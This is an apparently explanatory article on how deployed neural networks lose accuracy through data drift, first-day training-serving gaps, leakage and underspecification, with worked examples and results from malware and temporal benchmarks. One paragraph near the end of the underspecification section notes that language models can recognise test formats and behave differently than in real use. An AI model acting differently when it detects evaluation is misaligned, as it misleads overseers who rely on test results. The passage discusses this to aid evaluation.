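# Whether a neural network's trained weights stay valid while it is in use

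## What it means for trained weights to stay valid

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as a photograph, a sentence or a bank transaction, and returns an output, such as a class, a number or the next word. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs the network on examples with known correct answers y, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and use the network on new inputs, which is called deployment.

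Trained weights stay valid if the network keeps giving good answers over months or years of use. A smooth training run does not guarantee this. "Training stability" normally refers only to the run itself, and means that the loss falls and settles rather than swinging about or growing without limit. Weights stored in analog hardware can decay, but digital weights do not decay by themselves, so a frozen digital network keeps giving the same output for the same input. Its accuracy can still fall because of drift, which is change over time in the inputs and the correct answers.

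### Loss over time, and staleness

Suppose that at time t the pairs of inputs and correct answers follow a probability distribution p_t(x, y). The expected loss of weights w at time t is

L_t(w) = the average of ℓ(f_w(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from p_t,

where f_w is the network with weights w and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The weights stay put, and L_t(w) moves because p_t moves. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use the same quantity with two indices, one for the date of the model and one for the date of the data.

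It is tempting to say that weights are valid as long as L_t(w) stays low. But tasks also get harder and easier. Imagine a sales forecast that is off by 10% in an ordinary month and by 16% in a turbulent one. If a new model, trained on data from the turbulent month, is still off by 15%, then age explains only one of the six points. The rest is difficulty, and retraining will not remove it. The useful quantity is therefore a comparison between two sets of weights on the same data:

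staleness = L_t(w_old) − L_t(w_new),

where w_new comes from the same training procedure applied to current data. It can even be negative, for instance when there are too few recent examples to train on.

The literature does not always distinguish the two quantities. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines a relative "staleness cost" as the increase in one model's loss between the batch it was trained on and the current batch. Regol and colleagues object that this definition assumes the task's difficulty stays constant. In the forecast example, where difficulty changes, the measure would give six points of staleness instead of the correct one point.

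The opposite mistake is also possible, because staleness can build up while L_t(w_old) stays flat. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) studied four English tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date, including finding names in tweets and judging the sentiment of product reviews. Not every task showed a decline over time in models built on pretrained language representations, but retraining on more recent data improved results on all four.

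A grid can show both quantities. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) train one model for each cutoff date and test every model on every period, with cutoffs as rows and test periods as columns. Each row shows one model ageing, while each column compares models of different ages on the same data. The column comparison only approximates staleness, because later models also train on all the earlier data and so have more training data. Agarwal and Nenkova avoid this by training every model on an equal-sized slice of data from a single period.

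### What can change

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes the three standard cases in terms of p(x), how often each input occurs; p(y), how often each class occurs; p(y | x), the probability of each class given the input; and p(x | y), how often each input occurs within a class.

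In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a company's customers may grow older on average, while a customer of a given age and income behaves as before. In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for a given input changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new tax law, after which the same tax return may no longer count as compliant.

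Label shift can invalidate trained weights because it changes p(y | x) wherever the input leaves the class uncertain. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. If 1% of the population is sick, a person with the symptom has about an 8% chance of being sick. If 10% is sick, the chance is 50%. Weights that learned to output 8% are then badly wrong, even though the symptoms of the disease have not changed.

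Real cases often combine several kinds of shift. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes equal numbers of two products, each with a 10% defect rate, and then halves the rate for one of them. This is concept drift, but it also lowers the overall defect rate to 7.5% and changes the mix of products among the defective items. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism of methods that assume only covariate shift or only label shift, and analyses a family of shifts that includes both.

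Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call a change in p(x) "virtual drift" and a change in p(y | x) "real drift". They use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, as do Webb and colleagues and the survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). The narrower sense, a change in the correct answer for a given input, is more useful for judging weights, because no fixed model can be right both before and after such a change.

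### A straight line and a parabola

Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is a straight line, so it has two weights, a slope and an intercept. The line with the smallest average squared error has slope 1 and intercept −1/6. Its average squared error is 1/180, or about 0.006, so it would look excellent in a test on more data from the same range.

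If the inputs shift to lie between 1 and 2 while the rule stays the same, the old line fits poorly. At x = 1.5 it predicts 1.33, but the correct value is 2.25. Its average squared error over the new range is 1.34. A line fitted to that range, 3x − 13/6, brings the error back to 0.006. The staleness is the difference between these two errors, 4/3.

A model of the form a + bx + cx² would have stayed accurate. From exact data between 0 and 1 it recovers a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and those weights are right everywhere. The example is pure covariate shift, and the error comes from the earlier model's inability to express the rule, which statisticians call misspecification. A misspecified model converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be a poor one for later inputs. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues trace this result to Shimodaira (2000) in *When is Importance Weighting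 Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). A well-specified model avoids this problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, ordinary fitting on the old data alone approaches the optimal predictor for the new inputs as the sample grows.

Importance weighting is a known correction for the misspecified case. It counts each old example in proportion to how much more common its input has become. This requires the inputs from the two periods to overlap. In the example they don't, so no reweighting of the old data would produce the new line.

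The rule itself can also change. Suppose the inputs stay between 0 and 1, but the correct answer becomes x² + 1. At x = 0.5, the correct answer was 0.25 and is now 1.25. Any fixed function returns the same number for x = 0.5 in both periods, so if it is off by e in the first period, it is off by at least 1 − e in the second. The two squared errors add up to at least 1/2, and the same is true at every other input, so the average squared error is at least 1/4 in one of the periods, however much capacity the network has. Adding the date as an input does not help a network trained only on data from before the change, because those data contain no evidence of what comes after it.

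| Average squared error after the change | Old line | New line | Old curve | New curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs move to 1–2 | 1.34 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule becomes x² + 1 | 1.006 | 0.006 | 1 | 0 |

Neural networks can approximate a parabola very closely within their training range, but outside it they tend to behave like a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3. All of them fitted the parabola almost exactly in that range and departed from it just beyond. A network of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, continues past x = 3 at its last slope, following roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200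 instead of 40,000.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks, under idealised training, become linear along any direction away from the origin. They also found that two-layer networks whose units compute a square can extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer networks of the same units do not. This suggests that being able to represent the right rule is not enough, because the network must also learn it during training. Rocha and colleagues limit linear growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, and note that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant prediction instead.

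Some drift does no harm. The line x − 1/6 crosses the parabola near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, so if the inputs clustered around those two points, the line's loss would fall almost to zero. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes that many shifts also have no effect on a given real model's performance, and some improve it.

Telling the causes apart from data is harder than in an invented example. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in loss into three parts:

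- familiar inputs that were always hard and have become more frequent;
- a changed relation between inputs and answers;
- inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In one of their cases, which compares places rather than dates, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They can measure the second part only on inputs common to both distributions. If the parabola's inputs had jumped to the range from 1 to 2, nobody could have told from the data alone whether the rule had also changed.

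### How fast, how long, how soon

Drift can also be abrupt or gradual. Abrupt drift happens instantly or almost instantly, and Webb and colleagues give a stock market crash as an example. Gradual drift happens over a period, as when banks introduced cards with RFID chips and new types of fraud grew more common as more customers received the cards. Some researchers, including Cerqueira and colleagues, use "gradual" only for a changeover in which old and new patterns coexist, and call a continuous change "incremental".

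In recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back, as with the seasons. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) disputes that the seasons are drift, since a summer that comes every year is part of the pattern. Whether summer is drift for a particular set of weights depends on their training data. It is drift if the weights were fitted only to winter, but may not be if they were fitted to several full years with the date among the inputs.

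How much any of this matters depends on three durations. The first is the time the distribution takes to change appreciably. Webb and colleagues measure drift by its magnitude, the distance between the distributions at two dates, and by its path length, the total distance covered between those dates. Over a year, seasonal drift covers a long path but ends close to where it began, so last spring's weights may fit this spring better than last autumn's do. Distance between distributions is only a rough guide to loss. The jump from inputs below 1 to inputs above 1 is as large as a change in p(x) can be on the scale that Webb and colleagues use, yet it raised the line's loss by 4/3 and didn't change the curve's. Loss has to be measured directly, and how fast it rises varies widely between tasks.

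The other two durations are how long the weights are in use and how long it takes to replace them. Regol and colleagues say the costs of a replacement include computing, collecting and cleaning data, and the experts who deploy and maintain the model. Correct answers may also arrive late, as when a lender learns only months later whether a borrower has repaid.

Suppose that weights enter service two months after their training data ends and stay in use for six months. Their model age, counted from the end of the data, runs from two months to eight and averages five. Retraining every three months lowers the average to three and a half months, but no retraining schedule can bring it below two. If the distribution moves appreciably within two months, each new set of weights is already out of date when it enters service. This is in addition to any first-day gap, the difference between test results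 and accuracy in use before any ageing.

### Weights as a record

Webb and colleagues write that a learned model reflects the world as it was when the model was formed. This is almost literally true of the straight line. Fitted to x² on inputs between c and c + 1, the line has slope 2c + 1. Anyone who knows the true rule can tell from a slope of 1 that the training inputs began at 0, and from a slope of 3 that they began at 1. The curve has the weights 0, 0 and 1 in either case, so nobody can tell from them when or where the data came from.

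Weights depend on the period in which they were trained for two reasons. Either the model could not express the lasting rule, so training produced an approximation that suited the inputs of the time, or the rule itself was temporary. A large network can have both kinds of dependence at once. The name of a country's current president is a simple example of a temporary rule, and a network that stores it in its weights will keep giving that name after someone else takes office.

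## Differences between training and use that exist on the first day

A network can be less accurate in service than in testing before the world has had any time to change. Suppose a model scores 95% on its test set, gets 85% of cases right in its first week of service and gets 82% right six months later. It is then 13 points short of its test result, but only 3 of those points came with age. If A_test is the test accuracy, A_0 the accuracy of fresh weights in service and A_t the accuracy of the same weights at a later time t, then

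A_test − A_t = (A_test − A_0) + (A_0 − A_t).

The first bracket is the gap on the first day, and the second is the change since then, which includes both staleness and any change in how hard the task is.

A team that blames age for all 13 points will retrain, but even daily retraining with the same code and the same kind of data could recover only the 3 points lost since the first day, because the new weights will again score about 95% in testing and about 85% in service. Retraining can narrow the first-day gap if the team also changes the source of the data, for instance by training on inputs recorded in the live system. The improvement then comes from using data that matches the live system, not from using newer data, so year-old recordings might do nearly as well.

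Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured a difference of this kind at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model, a logistic regression much simpler than a neural network, predicts which patients will catch the gut infection *C. difficile*. They first tested it on 2019–20 records from a research database. They then ran it live for a year on a faster data feed, and afterwards extracted the same year's patient records from the research database. These records cover the same period as the live run but come from the same source as the original test, so comparing them with the other two datasets separates the effect of time from the effect of the feed.

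The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. It was 0.778 in the original test, 0.783 on the later year's database records and 0.767 in live use, so the change of year raised it by 0.005 and the live feed lowered it by 0.016. The net loss of 0.011 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so it may be chance. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities rose mostly with the change of year, from 0.163 to 0.186, and then only to 0.189 with the live feed. Retraining might have corrected the probabilities, but it could not have fixed the problems in the live feed.

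### Inputs that the live system computes differently

Much of the feed's effect came from patients' medication histories. When Ötles and colleagues replaced those inputs in the live data with the research database's version, which the model had been trained on, AUROC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of an input that counts a video's clicks so far. Suppose the training table holds each video's clicks after a full day, and a popular video has 1,000. The live system looks up the count after an hour, when the same video has 40. The network will rate this popular video as unpopular from the first request.

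*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, lists such mismatches among the causes of "training-serving skew", his term for any difference between performance in training and in service. His main remedy is to record inputs in the live system and train on the recordings. He reports that YouTube's home page improved significantly after its engineers did this. He also recommends sharing code between the training and live systems. Engineers can check for mismatches by running the same example through both systems. The outputs should be identical, and any difference is probably due to an engineering error.

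Faulty inputs can also look like ageing. Zinkevich describes a table at Google Play, Google's app store, that had been out of date for six months. Refreshing the table alone raised the install rate by 2%.

The last steps of preprocessing can differ too. If the training code scales each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1, but the live code leaves it between 0 and 255, every input is 255 times too large.

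Numerical precision can also differ between training and use. Engineers often round a network's weights before deploying it, because shorter numbers take less memory and make the network faster. For example, the straight line x − 1/6 was fitted earlier to a parabola between 0 and 1. Rounding both weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25 leaves the slope at 1 but moves the intercept from −0.167 to −0.25. This lowers every prediction by 1/12 and raises the average squared error from 0.0056 to 0.0125. Retraining on new data from the same range wouldn't help, because it would produce the same line and rounding would cause the same error again.

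### Information that is missing at prediction time

Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that will be unavailable when the model has to predict. Google gives the example of an online shop that predicts a day's revenue from that day's number of customers. If a typical customer spends $20, the network learns to multiply by 20 and does very well on past days. On the morning of a new day, nobody knows how many customers there will be, so the shop has to enter a guess, and the prediction can be no better than that guess. Retraining would not help, because the new model would need the same missing number.

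Leakage can also happen after training. An intrusion detector gives each event a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose the test month contains ten attacks, the lowest of which scores 0.62. An engineer who has seen these scores can set the threshold at 0.61 and catch all ten, but next month's attacks may score 0.55 and be missed. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) classes this as data snooping, along with using the test period to choose between saved versions of a network.

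Random splitting leaks information when examples resemble one another. Suppose a hospital has three X-rays of each patient and assigns the images to training and testing at random. Many patients will have images in both sets, so the network can do well on the test by recognising their anatomy instead of the disease, which it can't do with new patients.

### Random and time-ordered tests

Malware detection has the same problem, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family of 100 malicious apps appears in June, a random split might put 80 of them in the training set and 20 in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise near-copies of apps it was trained on. A detector already in use in June would have been trained on none of them. A time-ordered test reproduces that situation by training on apps up to a certain date and testing on later ones.

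Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-tested three published Android malware detectors in this way. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, trained on 2014 and tested on each month of the next two years. They set three rules:

- every training app must be older than every test app;
- the malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates;
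- the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10%.

The second rule stops a detector from succeeding by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by looking for a system function that did not exist when the malware was written. The third rule matters because researchers score detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged). When harmless apps are scarce, a detector has few chances to raise false alarms, so its precision rises, and its F1 score rises too. With 90% malware in both training and test data, two of the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even when they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones.

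The same two detectors did far worse with a realistic 10%. The table compares time-ordered tests with ten-fold tests, which divide the data at random into ten parts and test on each part once. It includes a later extension to 259,230 apps, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years.

| Study | Detector | F1, random test | F1, time-ordered test |
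|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | DREBIN (linear model) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid (decision trees) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | DREBIN (linear model) | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

To summarise a detector's results over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT:

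AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f_k + f_{k+1})/2,

where f_k is the score in month k and N is the number of months. A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1. Over 24 months, the F1 version was 0.64 for the neural network, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, although DREBIN was ahead of the neural network in the first few months. The neural network's advantage did not last in the longer study, where it scored below DREBIN.

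AUT does not separate the first-day gap from ageing. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 every month, although retraining would help only the first detector.

The same study contains a rough way to tell them apart. Pendlebury and colleagues also retrained two of the detectors every month on all the apps to date, which raised the AUT from 0.58 to 0.82 for DREBIN and from 0.32 to 0.68 for MaMaDroid. Monthly retraining recovered 0.24 of DREBIN's 0.33 shortfall against its random test, leaving 0.09, and 0.36 of MaMaDroid's 0.51, leaving 0.15. These figures are approximate because the retrained detectors also had more training data and were still up to a month old. But they suggest that most of the loss came from age, and that a substantial part would have remained under any practical retraining schedule.

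Random tests still estimate how accurate a model would be without drift, provided the data are otherwise realistic. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that random and time-ordered tests measure different things, and that only time-ordered tests measure what matters for deployment. Running both is useful because the results can be compared. Zinkevich expects some drop in performance between randomly held-out data and the next day's data, but takes a large drop as a sign that some inputs are sensitive to time.

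### Malware datasets from 2025 and 2026

Larger datasets show the same pattern over longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. A neural network had an F1 score of 0.97 on those two months, 0.57 on apps from 2016–17 and 0.48 on apps from 2018–25. The share of malware varies between years, which affects F1 but not the detector's miss rate, which rose from 2.5% to 52% and then 64%. False alarms stayed at or below 4% of harmless apps.

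In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained models only on apps from 2013. Their neural network, which used features read from each app's files, scored 0.91 on apps from 2014, 0.43 on those from 2016–17 and 0.28 on those from 2018–25. The decline was not always steady, as a decision-tree model that combined several types of feature scored 0.40 on apps from 2016–17 and 0.48 on those from 2018–25.

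Other tests showed smaller drops. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of EMBER, an established baseline for Windows malware, fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 between the earliest and latest quarters of a test set covering June 2023 to December 2024. Kan and colleagues had also found less drift in Windows malware than in Android malware.

Time-ordered tests also give lower accuracy than random ones when the task is to name the type of malware. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), average accuracy was 75% with a random split and 56% with a time-ordered one. New malware families are not a complete explanation for such drops, because *AndroTruth* (2025) reports much worse results in time order even when every family in the test set also appears in the training set.

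Time order alone does not make a test reliable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that cover 2014 to 2018 and follow all three rules. All five detectors scored higher on one dataset than on the other. One possible reason is that an app counted as malware in the easier dataset only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the threshold in the other was four. The datasets also dated apps differently. One used the date of first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and the other used a date inside the app file that attackers can change. A single cutoff date can also be favourable by chance, which is a reason to test many cutoffs in a grid like Holzinger and Colletti's.

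### Equal test scores, different networks

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and test score can still behave differently in use. This happens when the training data do not determine which of several solutions the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe this problem, called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

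Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors, with readings x₁ and x₂, and a model predicts the true temperature as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both sensors are always exactly right in the training data, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions in training and on test data where the sensors are also exactly right.

The starting weights determine which pair training produces. Since the two inputs are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.6 and −0.4, they end at 1 and 0, and the model relies entirely on the first sensor. If they start at −0.4 and 0.6, they end at 0 and 1, and if both start at 0, they end at one half each.

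If the second sensor reads one degree too high in service, the first model is still right, the second is off by a full degree, and the third by half a degree. A fault that exists at launch creates a first-day gap, while one that develops later looks like ageing. Retraining with a new random start may raise or lower the error without changing the test score, and more data in which the sensors agree will not help. Finding out which weights are right requires data in which the sensors disagree, together with the true temperature.

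This model can express the right rule, unlike the straight line fitted to a parabola, but its training data don't single that rule out. Large networks usually have far more than two spare weights, so engineers can check them for underspecification by training several copies from different random starts and comparing them on inputs that break the usual patterns. If the copies disagree there, their shared test score is a poor guide to how any one of them will behave on such inputs in use.

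Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. Test questions often have a recognisable form, such as a list of lettered answers or a scenario about an invented company. If a model responds differently to that form than to ordinary requests, its test results will misrepresent its behaviour in use from the first day. Testing it on samples of real requests can reveal the difference, but adding more questions of the same form will not.

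## How fast a fixed network loses accuracy

Models with frozen weights lose accuracy at different rates, so no general rate applies. Some keep almost all of their accuracy for ten years, while others lose a noticeable share within a year. The best-known averages also come from datasets that researchers chose partly based on how models behaved on them.

### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that models got worse with age in 91% of the cases they tested. They used 32 datasets from four fields:

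- flight delays at 15 US airports;
- closing prices of 11 companies in the S&P 500 share index;
- patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital;
- daily temperature and humidity in the Swiss city of Basel.

The study tested four types of model on each dataset: ridge regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty on large weights; a random forest and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees; and a basic neural network. This gave 128 pairs of model and dataset.

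Each simulated deployment begins on a random launch date t₀. The model trains on the year of data before t₀, stays frozen, and then makes predictions for a period that starts dT days later. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with random launch dates and model ages, and for each one they computed

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared error. If the MSE is 4 at launch and 6 after 200 days, E_rel(200) is 1.5. For each pair they plotted these ratios against model age, with curves for the median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles.

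The median ratio was close to 1 for new models. In some pairs, the error then grew gradually, no faster than linearly, and occasionally fell back. In others, it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then began to fail, while ridge regression trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other pairs still, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between the two percentile curves widened, so the result of any single deployment became harder to predict.

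Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal swings in error, and higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year, which is what recurring drift would produce.

The hospital data show that a learned relation can be temporary even when the quantity being predicted has no abrupt changes. Vela and colleagues chose all their datasets to have no such changes. When they refitted ridge regression on a sliding three-month window of waiting times, a patient's age and gender could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on the window.

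They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, because some models hold up on drifting data and others fail on data that look stable. The observation is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. Ageing always requires some drift, because the expected loss of frozen weights can only change if the distribution does. The amount of harm depends on the model, as with the straight line and the parabola. Random launch dates don't remove drift, because the world still changes between t₀ and t₀ + dT.

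### What the 91% figure supports

About a dozen pairs showed no degradation, since 91% of 128 is 116 or 117. Vela and colleagues do not state the rule they used to count a pair as degraded, so the 91% is not tied to a minimum loss or a length of time. They use a threshold of 2, at which the MSE has doubled, only in a separate plot of how likely models are to stay accurate on two example datasets. A pair whose median ratio climbed to 1.3 would not count as degraded under that threshold, but would under a rule that accepts any lasting rise. They also describe wider spreads and seasonal swings as degradation, so the 91% may include pairs whose typical error never rose.

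The same ratio can also describe very different losses of accuracy. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9 at launch, where R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. If the MSE doubles, E_rel is 2 whatever the starting R². If the outcome also varies as much as before, a model that started at 0.9 falls to 0.8 and may still be useful, but one that started at 0.7 falls to 0.4.

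The ratio also rises when the task gets harder, so it does not measure staleness alone. For a new model, the two errors in the ratio come from nearly the same dates, so the ratio is close to 1. As the dates move apart, one may fall in a calm month and the other in a turbulent one. The percentile curves can then separate even if fresh weights would do no better.

Share prices, which make up 11 of the 32 datasets and so 44 of the 128 pairs, raise a more specific problem. Suppose a share trades between $80 and $100 during the training year and later rises to $150. A random forest predicts averages of answers from its training data, so it can't predict more than $100, and its error is at least $50. If its typical error at launch was $2, its squared error has grown by a factor of at least 625. Ridge regression may have learned that tomorrow's price is close to today's, which is still true at $150.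 The forest does lose accuracy, but the cause is the choice of target. A model that predicted the daily percentage change would not have this problem, although it probably would not have reached an R² of 0.7, because daily changes in share prices are very hard to predict.

The 32 datasets are also less varied than they may appear, because 26 of them come from US airports and large US companies, which share holidays, weather systems and market swings. Excluding datasets with abrupt changes probably lowered the number of failures, while requiring a good fit at launch meant that every model started with accuracy it could lose.

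Vela and colleagues do not break the 91% down by type of model, but even if all 12 pairs that did not degrade were neural networks, at least 20 of the 32 neural network pairs got worse. That is good evidence that ageing is common among small networks trained on one year of data, but it does not apply to large networks with broader training. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for examining tissue samples, similarly says that the 91% is not an estimate of how many tools in its field will degrade.

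Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) published *Wild-Time*, a set of benchmarks that test how models perform as data changes over time. Its five datasets contain school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. Performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on held-out data from the training period. They tried 13 training methods, including several designed to make models robust to shifts in the data, and none closed the gap.

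Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually, so the 20% does not describe a typical task. It also isn't a rate, because the test periods differed in length. The yearbook models were trained on portraits from before 1970 and tested on several decades of later ones, while the satellite models were trained on images up to 2015 and tested on only the next two years.

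### Reading a drift matrix

To measure a rate, researchers can use the grid of training cutoffs and test periods from Holzinger and Colletti, who call it a drift matrix. Its entry M_ij is the score of a model trained through period i and tested on period j. Here is an invented example with three periods and scores in per cent:

| | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
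| Trained through period 1 | 90 | 84 | 76 |
| Trained through period 2 | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| Trained through period 3 | 88 | 90 | 88 |

The top-row model's score falls from 90 on period 1 to 76 on period 3, a loss of 14 points. The model trained through period 3 scores 88 on that period, so 12 of the 14 points are due to the older model's staleness. The other 2 are due to period 3 being harder than period 1.

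Holzinger and Colletti summarise each matrix with two averages. The in-period score is the average of the diagonal, which is 89.7 here. The future score is the average of the entries whose test period comes after the training data. These are 84, 76 and 85, which average 81.7. The decay is the in-period score minus the future score, or 8.0 points. Like E_rel, it includes changes in difficulty.

The future score combines results from short and long gaps between the training cutoff and the test period. With n equal periods, the average gap is (n + 1)/3 periods, so it grows with the length of the dataset. The portraits cover 104 yearly periods, which gives an average gap of about 35 years. The product reviews cover 20 half-years, for an average gap of three and a half years, and the research abstracts cover 26 years, for an average of nine. A 10-point loss on the portraits would therefore be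 a much slower decline than a 10-point loss on the reviews.

### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

The portraits show American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to classify each student as male or female. Holzinger and Colletti trained four families of network from scratch, each in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron treats the image as a list of pixels, with no information about which are neighbours. A convolutional network, or CNN, applies the same small filters across the whole image. A residual network adds shortcuts between the layers of a CNN. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine them.

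They also tested nine frozen pretrained encoders, which are networks that have already learned from a large collection of other images. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and only a small final layer learns the new task.

For the reviews, the task is to predict the Amazon star rating from the text, using a sample of 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. For the abstracts, it is to assign papers from 2000 to 2025 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, to seven subject categories. The networks trained for these two tasks all take word representations from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, as input, but combine them differently. The simplest network averages them and ignores word order, convolutional networks look for short phrases, recurrent networks read the words in sequence, and transformers relate all the words to one another. Seven or eight frozen encoders provide a comparison.

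The table shows a selection of the results. The in-period scores are calculated from the published future scores and decays. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the share of a model's advantage over uninformed guessing that it loses on later periods. Guessing gets 50% of the portraits right and has an AUROC of 50% on the abstracts. On the reviews, always predicting three stars gives an error of 2, because the error measure weights all five ratings equally. Higher scores are better except on the reviews, where the score is an error.

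| Model | In-period | Later periods | Decay | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Portraits (accuracy, %)** | | | | |
| Large CNN | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |
| **Reviews (balanced squared error)** | | | | |
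| Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 | 10% |
| Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 7% |
| Small word-averaging network | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 | 6% |
| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 | 4% |
| **Abstracts (average AUROC, %)** | | | | |
| Medium recurrent network | 98.1 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Small word-averaging network | 97.3 | 93.9 | 3.4 | 7% |
| ModernBERT, frozen | 97.4 | 94.9 | 2.5 | 5% |
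| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 92.6 | 86.1 | 6.5 | 15% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks most accurate within their training period tend to lose accuracy fastest, while frozen encoders start less accurate and decline more slowly. On the portraits, CNNs and residual networks lost between 12.3 and 13.9 points, and the frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4. On the reviews, the recurrent networks had some of the lowest errors within the training period and the largest increases in error afterward. The abstracts were an exception, since every network family started within about a point of the others and lost about 3 points.

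Their explanation is that a network with a strong built-in structure learns the details that best separate the classes at the time, such as features of hairstyle or image quality, and that these details change soonest. They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect each prediction. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the CNN's most influential pixels shrank to two spots at the eyes, while the multilayer perceptron's stayed spread over the whole picture. The maps are consistent with the explanation but don't test it, because nobody removed the suspected details to see whether accuracy then fell more slowly.

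### Lower starting points and knowledge of later years

Guessing scores 50% on a two-way choice, so a network that starts at 66% can lose only 16 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 93% can lose 43. On the portraits, this difference in starting accuracy accounts for most of the apparent advantage of frozen encoders. The large CNN lost 32% of its lead over guessing and ConvNeXt-S lost 31%. DINOv3-S lost half of its lead, even though it lost the fewest points of any encoder.

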